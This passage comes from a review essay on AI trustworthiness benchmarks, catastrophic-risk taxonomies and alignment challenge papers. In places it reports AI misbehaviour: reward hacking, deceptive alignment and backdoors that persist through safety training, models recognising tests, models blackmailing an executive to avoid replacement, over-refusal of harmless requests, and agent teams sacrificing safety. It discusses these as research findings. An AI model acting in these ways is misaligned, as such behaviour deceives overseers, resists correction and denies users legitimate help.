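Survey writers still adopted much of the governance vocabulary. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness, privacy and transparency in almost the same words as NIST. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) combined governance principles with earlier lists for language models and kept six categories: robustness, reliability, fairness, toxicity, privacy and interpretability. All six are properties of the model, so the list no longer covers the organization behind it.

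### Seven categories and 29 subcategories

*Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), by Liu, Yao and colleagues at ByteDance, is meant to give developers a way to check how well a model is aligned. The team chose its categories by considering how many uses of language models a failure would affect and by reading the literature. They then tested six models in eight of the 29 subcategories. The models ranged from the original GPT-3, which had no alignment training, to GPT-4.

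| Category | Subcategories | Example of a test and its result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration, sycophancy | 300 questions, each with a correct and an invented answer; GPT-4 did best |
| Safety | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation | 984 unsafe prompts; ChatGPT and GPT-4 refused nearly all |
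| Fairness | Injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, disparate performance | 361 questions inviting a stereotype about women; GPT-4 declined fewer than 60% |
| Resistance to misuse | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted content | 1,000 passages from a Harry Potter novel; GPT-4 continued 18% almost word for word |
| Explainability and reasoning | Lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning | 300 pairs of events; GPT-4 scored under 70% on the harder of two questions about causes |
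| Social norms | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity | Covered by the safety test |
| Robustness | Prompt attacks, distribution shift, interventional effects, poisoning | 1,000 sentences with added typing errors; every model became less consistent |

Models with more alignment training usually did better, but not in every category. Copying from the novel, for instance, had no clear relation to alignment. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying depends more on whether the novel was in the training data.

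To test for misuse, Liu and colleagues asked each model to write propaganda against celebrities, recruit terrorists and produce code for cyberattacks. The original GPT-3 passed more often than a later version trained to follow instructions. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the original had not understood the task. Asked for false stories about a singer, it produced unrelated nonsense, which GPT-4, used as the judge, counted as a refusal. They warn that teaching a model to follow instructions without also making it trustworthy could do more harm than leaving it unaligned.

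Another test asked for arguments in favor of extreme and harmful political opinions, and the more aligned models scored lower because they complied more often. But one of the prompts asked for an argument that all welfare programs should end. A student preparing for a debate might ask for that, and many people would want the model to help. The researchers also had a language model generate the list of opinions, so whether a low score indicates a problem depends partly on whether the reader considers those opinions extreme and harmful.

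Using GPT-4 to judge answers, including its own, is an obvious weakness. The team acknowledges it and had people audit the results.

### TrustLLM and DecodingTrust

Sun and colleagues reviewed about 500 papers and arrived at eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets. They didn't test transparency and accountability because both are hard to measure.

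The main finding was that trustworthiness usually rose with general ability. For example, a model that understands language well is better at recognizing a stereotype. Models that companies kept private mostly did better than those anyone could download, although Meta's downloadable Llama 2 models beat the private ones on many tasks. Weak results were widespread. GPT-4, the best model at recognizing stereotypes, got only 65% right, and nearly all the models leaked some information when tested on emails from the energy company Enron.

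Many models also refused harmless requests. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues call this over-alignment, and suspect that such models had memorized what dangerous prompts look like without learning to judge what the user wanted. A model like that might refuse to explain how to kill a process that has frozen a computer.

The earlier *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared only two model families, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in more depth. It tested them from eight perspectives, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions designed to mislead them. Given ordinary instructions and innocuous text to continue, GPT-4 had a 0.3% probability of producing toxic language, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5. With misleading instructions, the probability rose to 100% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy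 on standard tests but also easier to mislead, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

The three projects file the same failures in different places. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users regardless of the facts.

| Failure | *Trustworthy LLMs* | *TrustLLM* | *DecodingTrust* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | Safety | Privacy | Privacy |
| Toxic language | Social norms | Safety | Toxicity |
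| Giving in to a jailbreak | Robustness | Safety | Tested under several headings |
| Sycophancy | Reliability | Truthfulness | No heading |

Resistance to the same attack could therefore count as "robustness" in one report and "safety" in another. Engineers who certify car components use "robustness" even more narrowly, often to mean resistance to small changes in an image.

The scores are out of date because developers have replaced all of these models. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) had already repeated some earlier tests and found that GPT-4 and other leading models met more of the criteria.

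### Later frameworks

In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), several members of the TrustLLM team widened the subject from language models to generative models in general. Other researchers have narrowed it, writing lists of dimensions for a single profession.

*SciTrust 2.0* (2025) tests models for scientific work on truthfulness, resistance to attacks, scientific safety and scientific ethics. General-purpose commercial models did better overall on all four than models specialized in science.

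*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) divides trustworthiness in mental health into eight dimensions, including resistance to sycophancy and whether a model notices that a user is in crisis and directs them to help. No model excelled in all eight. General-purpose models had marked problems with sycophancy and ethics. Specialized models held conversations reasonably well but did poorly when risk was high or when they needed to recognize the limits of their role.

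Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers often test whether these steps lead to the answer by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes. But a robust model may notice the altered step, ignore it and still answer correctly, and the test would then mark its reasoning as unfaithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this conflict between robustness and faithfulness as an open problem. It also finds that researchers have built fewer tests of privacy and fairness for these models than of safety and robustness.

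### Two models, three rankings

Anyone choosing between models has to combine the dimensions somehow. Suppose two chatbots have the scores below, out of 100, and that a law firm and a school weight the dimensions differently.

| | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Law firm's weights | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
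| School's weights | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. The law firm cares most about accurate citations and confidential files, and for it A wins:

A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 80

B: 0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.3 × 75 = 74

For the school, B scores 81.5 and A scores 71. In general, A's lead over B is 20t − 30s + 5f − 5p, where t, s, f and p are the weights of truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. If fairness and privacy have equal weight, A leads whenever truthfulness has more than 1.5 times the weight of safety, but a buyer can't determine by measurement whether it should.

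A single score also doesn't show how a model got it. A third chatbot that refuses every request would never say anything dangerous, endorse a stereotype or leak an address, so simple tests might give it 100 for safety, fairness and privacy, and zero for truthfulness. Its average would be 75, the same as A's, and on the school's weights it would score 80, well above A. The original GPT-3 passed its misuse tests for a similar reason. Sun and colleagues guard against this by testing responses to harmless prompts as part of safety, and they publish a ranking for each task.

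Even a score for one dimension is an average. B's 90 for safety might mean that B fails on 10% of every kind of dangerous request, or that it handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on a tenth. If that last kind is questions about self-harm, the school should not buy B.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to remedy this by keeping a profile of eight dimensions and adding overrides, so that a critical safety failure counts against a model however well it does elsewhere. With a minimum safety score of 65, for example, the law firm could not choose A. Overrides are better than an average for any buyer who faces a disaster that good results elsewhere cannot make up for. Somebody still has to set the minimum, and the framework has not yet been validated in actual use.

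### How well the case for lists holds up

Dimension lists are useful in practice because a developer can test each property before every release and see which got worse. Regulators already use words such as "fairness" and "privacy", so a ministry buying a chatbot can ask for results under those headings without knowing how the model works.

The names of the dimensions may be easier to understand than the scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that neither high overall accuracy nor equal figures for different groups is enough to establish fairness, because the right criterion depends on the task. Lists of dimensions also tend to omit the properties that are hardest to measure. *TrustLLM* has no score for accountability, which regulators care a great deal about. None of the three lists from 2023 and 2024 has a heading for human oversight, although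 it came first on the European list and resembles controllability, one of the Peking University survey's four objectives. The two frameworks from autumn 2026 include it again.

Reading the results one dimension at a time makes most sense if the dimensions are independent, but often they are not. If general ability raises several scores, adding them up counts that ability several times. Sun and colleagues treat usefulness as separate from their eight dimensions, but their results show that it is closely related to them.

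Improving one property can also damage another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general human preferences. The training did not reliably improve all five, and often made some of them worse. A regulator who had approved a model's privacy would therefore need to test it again after the developer trained the model to be more polite.

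Some of these conflicts come from the training method. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three models and found that under 1% of each model's parameters could produce refusals on their own. They then confined safety training to those parameters. The resulting models refused harmless requests 58% less often than models given ordinary safety training, and also gave fewer harmful answers. The models were small, but the result suggests that developers can make models safe without accepting over-refusal.

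No list of dimensions can be complete for every purpose. Liu and colleagues claim to cover only what they think needs attention now, not the whole of trustworthiness. In *SURE*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the criteria vary with country, culture and company policy. Their employer, Korea Telecom, doesn't want its models to give professional advice on medicine, law or finance. Under their scoring, a reply to a request for such advice gets zero out of four if it gives accurate general information but neither declines nor recommends an expert. The same reply could do well on a test of truthfulness. A list can still be complete enough for one company's product if the company revises it when the product changes. For instance, a chatbot that becomes able to send emails needs tests of what it does as well as what it writes.

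A more basic premise is that a model behaves the same in use as it does under test. No list of dimensions can guarantee this, because a model that recognizes tests could pass on every dimension and still behave differently in use. Many of the tests are easy to recognize. For example, hardly any real user would write the ByteDance study's question about who is bad at math, which has the options "Women", "Men" and "Refuse to answer".

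High scores can mislead even when the model has no hidden intention. Liu and colleagues say one advantage of their method of writing test questions is that it can also produce training data. But a model trained on hundreds of such questions may learn to decline multiple-choice questions about women and still give a woman worse career advice. Korea Telecom tests its model on prompts kept out of training, which prevents memorization. But the same process produces both the test and training prompts, so a model may still score well by learning their style.

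*A Unified Evaluation Framework* also assesses whether the evaluation itself is valid, reliable and reproducible. Reproducibility is little help if a model can recognize a test, since the model would probably recognize it every time. Validity is harder to establish and would take evidence from outside the test, such as records of real use or measurements of the model's internal workings. The ByteDance team made a modest start on internal measurements by comparing a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it had calculated. They had no access to those probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they estimated them by asking each question 20 times.

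## Overviews of catastrophic risk organized by source of harm

Some overviews start from possible disasters and work back to their causes, because a model can pass every test of trustworthiness and still contribute to a disaster, for example if terrorists misuse it or rival armies let it control their missiles. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts an event as catastrophic if it has devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and as existential if humanity could never recover from it. By these definitions, a pandemic that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential, while a permanent world dictatorship would be existential even if it killed few people.

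The Peking University survey sorts its field by research method, so it can cover everything researchers do but has less room for other remedies, such as liability law or a treaty. Sorting by source of harm makes those remedies easier to include, but the same method can appear in several places. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend software that detects unusual behavior both as a defense against misuse and as one of a company's precautions against accidents.

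### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote their overview for general readers and included fictional stories. The four sources of risk they cover are malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Google DeepMind's later safety plan also has four risk areas, though it divides the risks differently.

Malicious use becomes more dangerous as AI gives more people the means to do great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create a new pathogen, and argue that the risk grows in proportion to that number. Well-meaning developers can add to the risk, since only one of them has to release a dangerous model by mistake. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that such a model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes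 it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The overview proposes remedies that include checking customers, removing biological knowledge from general-purpose models, and making developers legally liable. It also warns that restricting access carries its own risk, because keeping AI in a few hands could help a government entrench itself.

In an AI race, competitors do dangerous things because they fear that holding back would be worse. Generals might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons, which could lead to human extinction, if they thought they would otherwise have a 99% chance of losing a war. Companies have similar incentives. Ford, for example, developed the Pinto in only 25 months to compete with imported cars, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions.

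Hendrycks and colleagues also expect competition to act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. Systems vary, developers build new models on successful ones, and some systems spread faster than others. A system that breaks the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, and could win business from its law-abiding competitor. The comparison is imperfect because developers choose which systems to copy, as dog breeders do, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition forces companies to choose whatever sells. They propose regulation that binds all competitors, international agreements with verification, human control of nuclear launches, and perhaps a joint public project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

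Organizational accidents can happen without any rival or enemy. The Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely ended. At OpenAI, researchers cleaning up code accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, so a model meant to learn to write uplifting replies instead learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to appoint chief risk officers, have outsiders test their models by attacking them, release models in stages and assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

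They also want companies to show that safety research improves safety faster than it improves general ability. Training a model on users' preferences, for example, makes it less toxic but also better at planning and writing code. Many of the trustworthiness scores in *TrustLLM* rose with general ability, so they might fail this requirement.

Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests. The overview discusses reward hacking (which it calls proxy gaming), power-seeking, deception and goal drift. Goal drift could happen as it does in people, who may first want money for what it buys and later for its own sake. Similarly, an AI that usually succeeded when it had more computing power might come to seek computing power as an end in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is their most speculative topic. They recommend against giving AI open-ended goals, such as making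 as much money as possible, and against using it in infrastructure that people depend on too much to switch off. They also propose research on model honesty and an international off-switch, which rival countries would have to agree on while racing to develop AI.

### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who was responsible and what they intended. It uses a method from safety engineering in which every question has a yes or no answer, so that every case falls into a category. Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover every case.

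| Question about the AI's creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

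The most distinctive category is diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Critch and Russell imagine a slower and larger version, in which automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is too slow. Each company pursues profit and market share, and together they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. This could happen without any program malfunctioning or resisting human control, so testing each one separately might not reveal the danger. Critch and Russell recommend regulating algorithms somewhat as governments regulate food and drugs, and setting up institutions to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide.

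### A leak from a hurried laboratory

Suppose a laboratory learns that a rival will release a new model on Friday. To be first, it skips a security check, and someone copies the laboratory's model from a badly protected server. Criminals then use the copy to break into hospital computers and demand ransoms.

Hendrycks and colleagues would find three sources of harm in this incident. The race explains the hurry, poor organization the leak, and malicious use the attack. They describe a very similar sequence and do not pick one source as the real one. Naming all three helps with prevention, since a rule binding both companies might have removed the reason to hurry, and better security might have stopped the theft. It is less helpful for statistics, because a ministry counting incidents by source would have to count this one three times or choose one source arbitrarily.

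Critch and Russell's questions are meant to lead to a single answer, but that answer depends on what a company's managers knew. Critch and Russell give a lab leak as an example of an impact that was bigger than expected. Yet a company racing to release a model presumably expects it to have a major impact. The harm counts as worse than expected if the managers thought the model was safe, but as willful indifference if their head of security had warned them in writing.

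The scheme's questions concern the AI's creators, but the discussion of criminal weaponization includes people who alter someone else's system, such as a delivery drone. If the thieves modified the model, they might count as its creators. The scheme is therefore better suited to an inquiry with access to the company's emails than to a regulator trying to prevent the next leak.

### How deep learning could produce misaligned goals

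In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) focus on rogue AI. They ask whether the worries in early AGI reviews, which drew heavily on theories of ideal agents, also apply to systems trained like today's language models. They assume that developers create AGI by training a large model to predict data and then using RLHF. Their argument has roughly seven premises.

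The first premise is that human feedback sometimes rewards the wrong behavior. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between a ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Ngo and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as the work people judge gets harder. Newer evidence supports the premise. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had been finding loopholes in evaluations more often.

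The next premise is that capable models will understand their own situation, including what their supervisors check. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Once a model has this knowledge, punishing bad behavior may teach it to misbehave only where nobody will notice. The evidence for this premise has also grown, because Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguished tests from real use.

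The third premise is that models will plan toward internally represented goals, some of which will apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. A model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French, which suggests it had learned something as general as obedience. According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This shows agents could complete longer tasks, but they might do so through a series of habitual steps without any lasting goal.

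The fourth premise is that some of the goals will be misaligned. Ngo and colleagues argue that training favors goals that consistently go with reward. If many tasks require money or computing power, for example, a model may learn to seek them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Its answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. This shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, whereas the premise concerns ordinary training.

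The fifth premise, that broad goals give a system reasons to seek power, is the early AGI reviews' argument about convergent instrumental goals. Ngo and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that, in many environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to greater power. Developers do not choose goals at random, however. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

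Sixth, training may protect a misaligned goal instead of removing it. If a model's goal concerns only the next few minutes, the model will pursue it immediately, and training will change the goal. A model with a longer-term goal may behave well throughout training so that people trust it, release it and leave its goals alone. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave after a certain date, and the behavior often survived safety training in the largest models. Models that can recognize when they are being tested have one of the abilities that deceptive alignment requires, but this doesn't show that they have a long-term goal to protect.

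Last, misaligned AGIs could gain control of important sources of power, perhaps by inventing weapons or by making themselves indispensable to companies and governments. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgment predates the mathematical breakthroughs of late 2026. It needs updating, although skill at mathematics is different from skill at evading control.

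The premises about goals are the hardest to test because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. Ngo and colleagues concede that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal, but argue that these are still worth studying because new behavior can appear with little warning.

### The international report

Governments commissioned the international report to get a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition.

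Several people who wrote the papers above also contributed to the report. Russell was a senior adviser, Mindermann advised the chair on science, and Hendrycks was an informal reviewer. Any agreement between the report and their papers is therefore not fully independent.

The report divides risks into three groups.

| Group | Risks it covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
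| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, effects on people's ability to make their own choices |

It has no separate group for races or organizational failures. It covers competitive pressure as an obstacle to managing risk, which makes sense because a race harms people mainly by making other failures more likely. It would put the hospital attack under cyberattacks and the hurry that led to it in another chapter.

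The report's main difficulty is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The report therefore separates well-documented harms, such as fraud, from those based on laboratory studies or theory, and lists gaps in the evidence.

They handle disagreement similarly, by reporting the competing views. On employment, for example, some economists expect new jobs to replace lost ones, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They also present four scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. This lets people who disagree work on one document, but policymakers cannot learn from it which economists are right.

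A yearly report also dates quickly. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, between the first edition and the second.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that these arguments rely on long chains of speculation. Nordmann, a critic cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, similarly objected that writers on nanotechnology begin with what might happen and soon treat it as something that demands action now. The objection has some force against the argument from deep learning. Someone who gives each of its seven premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 21% chance. At 50% for each premise, the chance is below 1%.

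Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their argument does not rest on a single chain of premises. A terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen even if no AI developed a goal of its own, and people could gradually hand over control without any AI seizing it. This is a good reply for catastrophic risk as a whole, but it does not make the premises about misaligned goals more likely.

Other critics share Dennett's worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and their colleague Angelina McMillan-Major made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted people to focus on harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that society can work on both kinds of problem, as it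 does with different diseases, and that present harms can grow into catastrophes. Mass surveillance, for instance, could help a dictatorship become permanent. Critch and Russell likewise treat racism and misinformation as threats to humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilization.

The reply works best where one measure helps with both problems, as an outside audit might. It is weaker when a regulator has few inspectors and must choose where to send them. The 2026 international report made a similar choice when it dropped the earlier edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It left the dropped subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

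The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probability estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Both later contributed to the 2026 report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution when so much is at stake. This argument is persuasive for fairly cheap precautions such as better security at laboratories. But they also want AI development to be slow enough to keep existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. That threshold is about a hundredth of the asteroid risk in Sotala and Yampolskiy's comparison. Nobody has a method that could show whether AI meets such a standard, so a government that adopted it would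 not know when to let development speed up.

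## Large multi-author papers on unsolved challenges

A challenge paper is organized around open problems, such as how to show that AI meets a given risk threshold. A survey of methods for training data would describe the known ways of filtering out harmful text, whereas a challenge paper would explain why the filters miss so much and outline open questions about what might work better. A survey goes out of date when new methods appear, while a challenge paper does so when someone solves one of its problems or discovers a new one.

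### Two earlier lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that the designers of a machine-learning system did not intend. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought public discussion focused too much on superintelligence, and wanted problems that people could start experimenting on immediately.

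"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees the mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask people whether they still want each object it finds (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

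"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how a good challenge paper can help students avoid flawed ideas, in this case two simple ways to limit a robot's side effects. Penalizing the robot for the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room and its state at the start would lead it to stop other people from changing the room too. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but doing nothing can itself be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

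Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the first list. The new list has four areas: robustness to rare events and attackers, monitoring, alignment, and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in an AI system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by the institutions in charge of it. The paper also added the problem of unplanned abilities emerging in large models.

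### Eighteen challenges for language models

Anwar and colleagues narrow the subject to large language models and cover it at far greater length. They sort 18 challenges into three groups.

| Group | Challenges | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Learning from examples in a prompt; estimating capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; agents; groups of agents; trade-offs between safety and performance | 68 |
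| Development and deployment | Pretraining; fine-tuning; evaluation; interpretability; jailbreaks and hidden instructions; poisoned data and backdoors | 63 |
| Sociotechnical | Choice of values; malicious use; trustworthiness; social and economic effects; governance | 83 |

"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" acknowledges that its focus is mainly technical, as are 13 of its 18 challenges. But the five sociotechnical challenges contain 39% of its research questions. The challenges vary widely in size, with 34 questions on governance and only nine on groups of agents.

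The questions also vary in size, although each is supposed to suit a dissertation. A student could plausibly find out in a few years how a model's size affects its vulnerability to poisoned training data. Question 183, whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, would take longer to answer.

Anwar and colleagues define their three main terms separately. A system is aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, even if it fails. It is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned and undesirable harm. They use "assurance" much as safety engineers do, but apply it to evidence of alignment as well as safety.

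However, the challenges go beyond the definitions, which makes the list less tidy but more useful. The definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, yet malicious use is one of the 18 challenges. The chapter on values explicitly drops the assumption that a model should follow its developer.

### The selection rule and what it leaves out

A challenge qualifies as foundational if assuring safety and alignment would be very difficult without overcoming it. The authors preferred unambiguous challenges that are ready for research, which suits the junior researchers they mainly wrote for. They also wanted to rebut the view that academics without enormous computing budgets can no longer do important work, which gave them another reason to choose problems a university group can start on.

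The drawback of the rule is that it favors problems for which somebody already has an approach. It leaves speculative topics, including much of what concerns superhuman AI, to other papers. But speculative problems can become urgent within a few years. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues listed automated hacking as a problem, though they called the severity of the risk speculative. By 2026 AI developers reported that they could no longer rule out a high level of cyber risk from their own models. A strict preference for undisputed problems might have kept hacking off the 2021 list.

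In their limitations section, Anwar and colleagues say their list of challenges is not exhaustive and their governance chapter leans toward the United States, Europe and China. They leave out image generators, recommender systems, models for biology and learning-based robots. They also deliberately omit several research programs, including the theory of ideal agents and provably safe systems. They expect some challenges to disappear as a side effect of better models.

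"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" (2024) faults "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) for lacking an explicit focus on language models. That is accurate, but the earlier papers' generality also makes them useful for newer systems. The 2016 paper's example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its path applies, without changes to the underlying problem, to a coding agent that deletes a colleague's files because they are in the way.

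### Three challenges two years later

The challenge on groups of agents arises because individually safe agents may be unsafe together. One sub-problem is that models get most of their training alone. Question 54 is therefore how pretraining, prompting and safety fine-tuning affect an agent's behavior among other agents.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) have answered part of this question. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445.

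Teams of agents mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents running on the same model. On one task, teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The drop was about five points or less for two weaker models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents. Much of the difference came from agents that kept to their own part of the job and left the danger to someone else. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

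Good behavior that a model learns alone does not reliably carry over to a team, and there is now a partial explanation for cooperative teams of identical models. The question in the 2024 paper probably did not prompt the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, since they cite that paper as an example of work on individual systems.

Question 55 is how to measure cooperation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which agents serve different people who share a scarce resource. When agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. In a simulated clinic, stricter instructions on booking urgent patients raised the same model's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The remedies worked well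 but differed between settings.

Another sub-problem is that agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a case in which a shared warning led agents to respond in a way that left the group worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. Anwar and colleagues had wondered whether giving each agent a different personality would help, but a different random number may sometimes be enough. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving agents different numbers barely changed how many chose option A overall (158 of 216, against 160). But the choices within groups became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups then finished all their jobs.

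Pretraining is one example from the second group. Models learn from internet text that includes harmful material, and a little extra training can undo the fine-tuning meant to make them safe. One sub-problem is that the usual filters miss text that is harmful only in context and remove too much writing by and about marginalized groups. Question 69 is how to detect harmful data better, and question 76 is whether developers can pretrain a model so that it strongly resists learning a particular harmful task.

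Researchers have made progress on the second of these. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text with others trained on unfiltered text. A strong filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9% from the final stage. Filtering made it harder for someone with a copy of the model to tamper with its safeguards, and adding two later safeguards made the model more resistant still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document from an international meeting, calls careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model anyone can download.

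Filtering works best for subjects that a filter can recognize, such as weapons. It is much less effective against stereotypes, which appear throughout ordinary writing. It also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt. The 2024 conclusion that filters are insufficient therefore still holds for harm that depends on context, but it now looks too pessimistic for dangerous technical knowledge.

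The third example is malicious use, specifically in cybersecurity. Question 151 is how far language models reduce the expertise needed for a successful cyberattack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that attackers used an Anthropic model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025, and that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

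These figures make it more pressing to know whether a beginner can now do what only an experienced gang could do before, but they don't quite answer that question. An experienced gang that automates its work saves time, which doesn't show that a beginner could do the same work. Answering the question would require comparing people with similar skills, some with a model and some without. Defenders can also use a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. The Singapore document still lists as priorities harder tests of hacking ability and a better understanding of how attackers might use AI.

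### Setting priorities at a meeting

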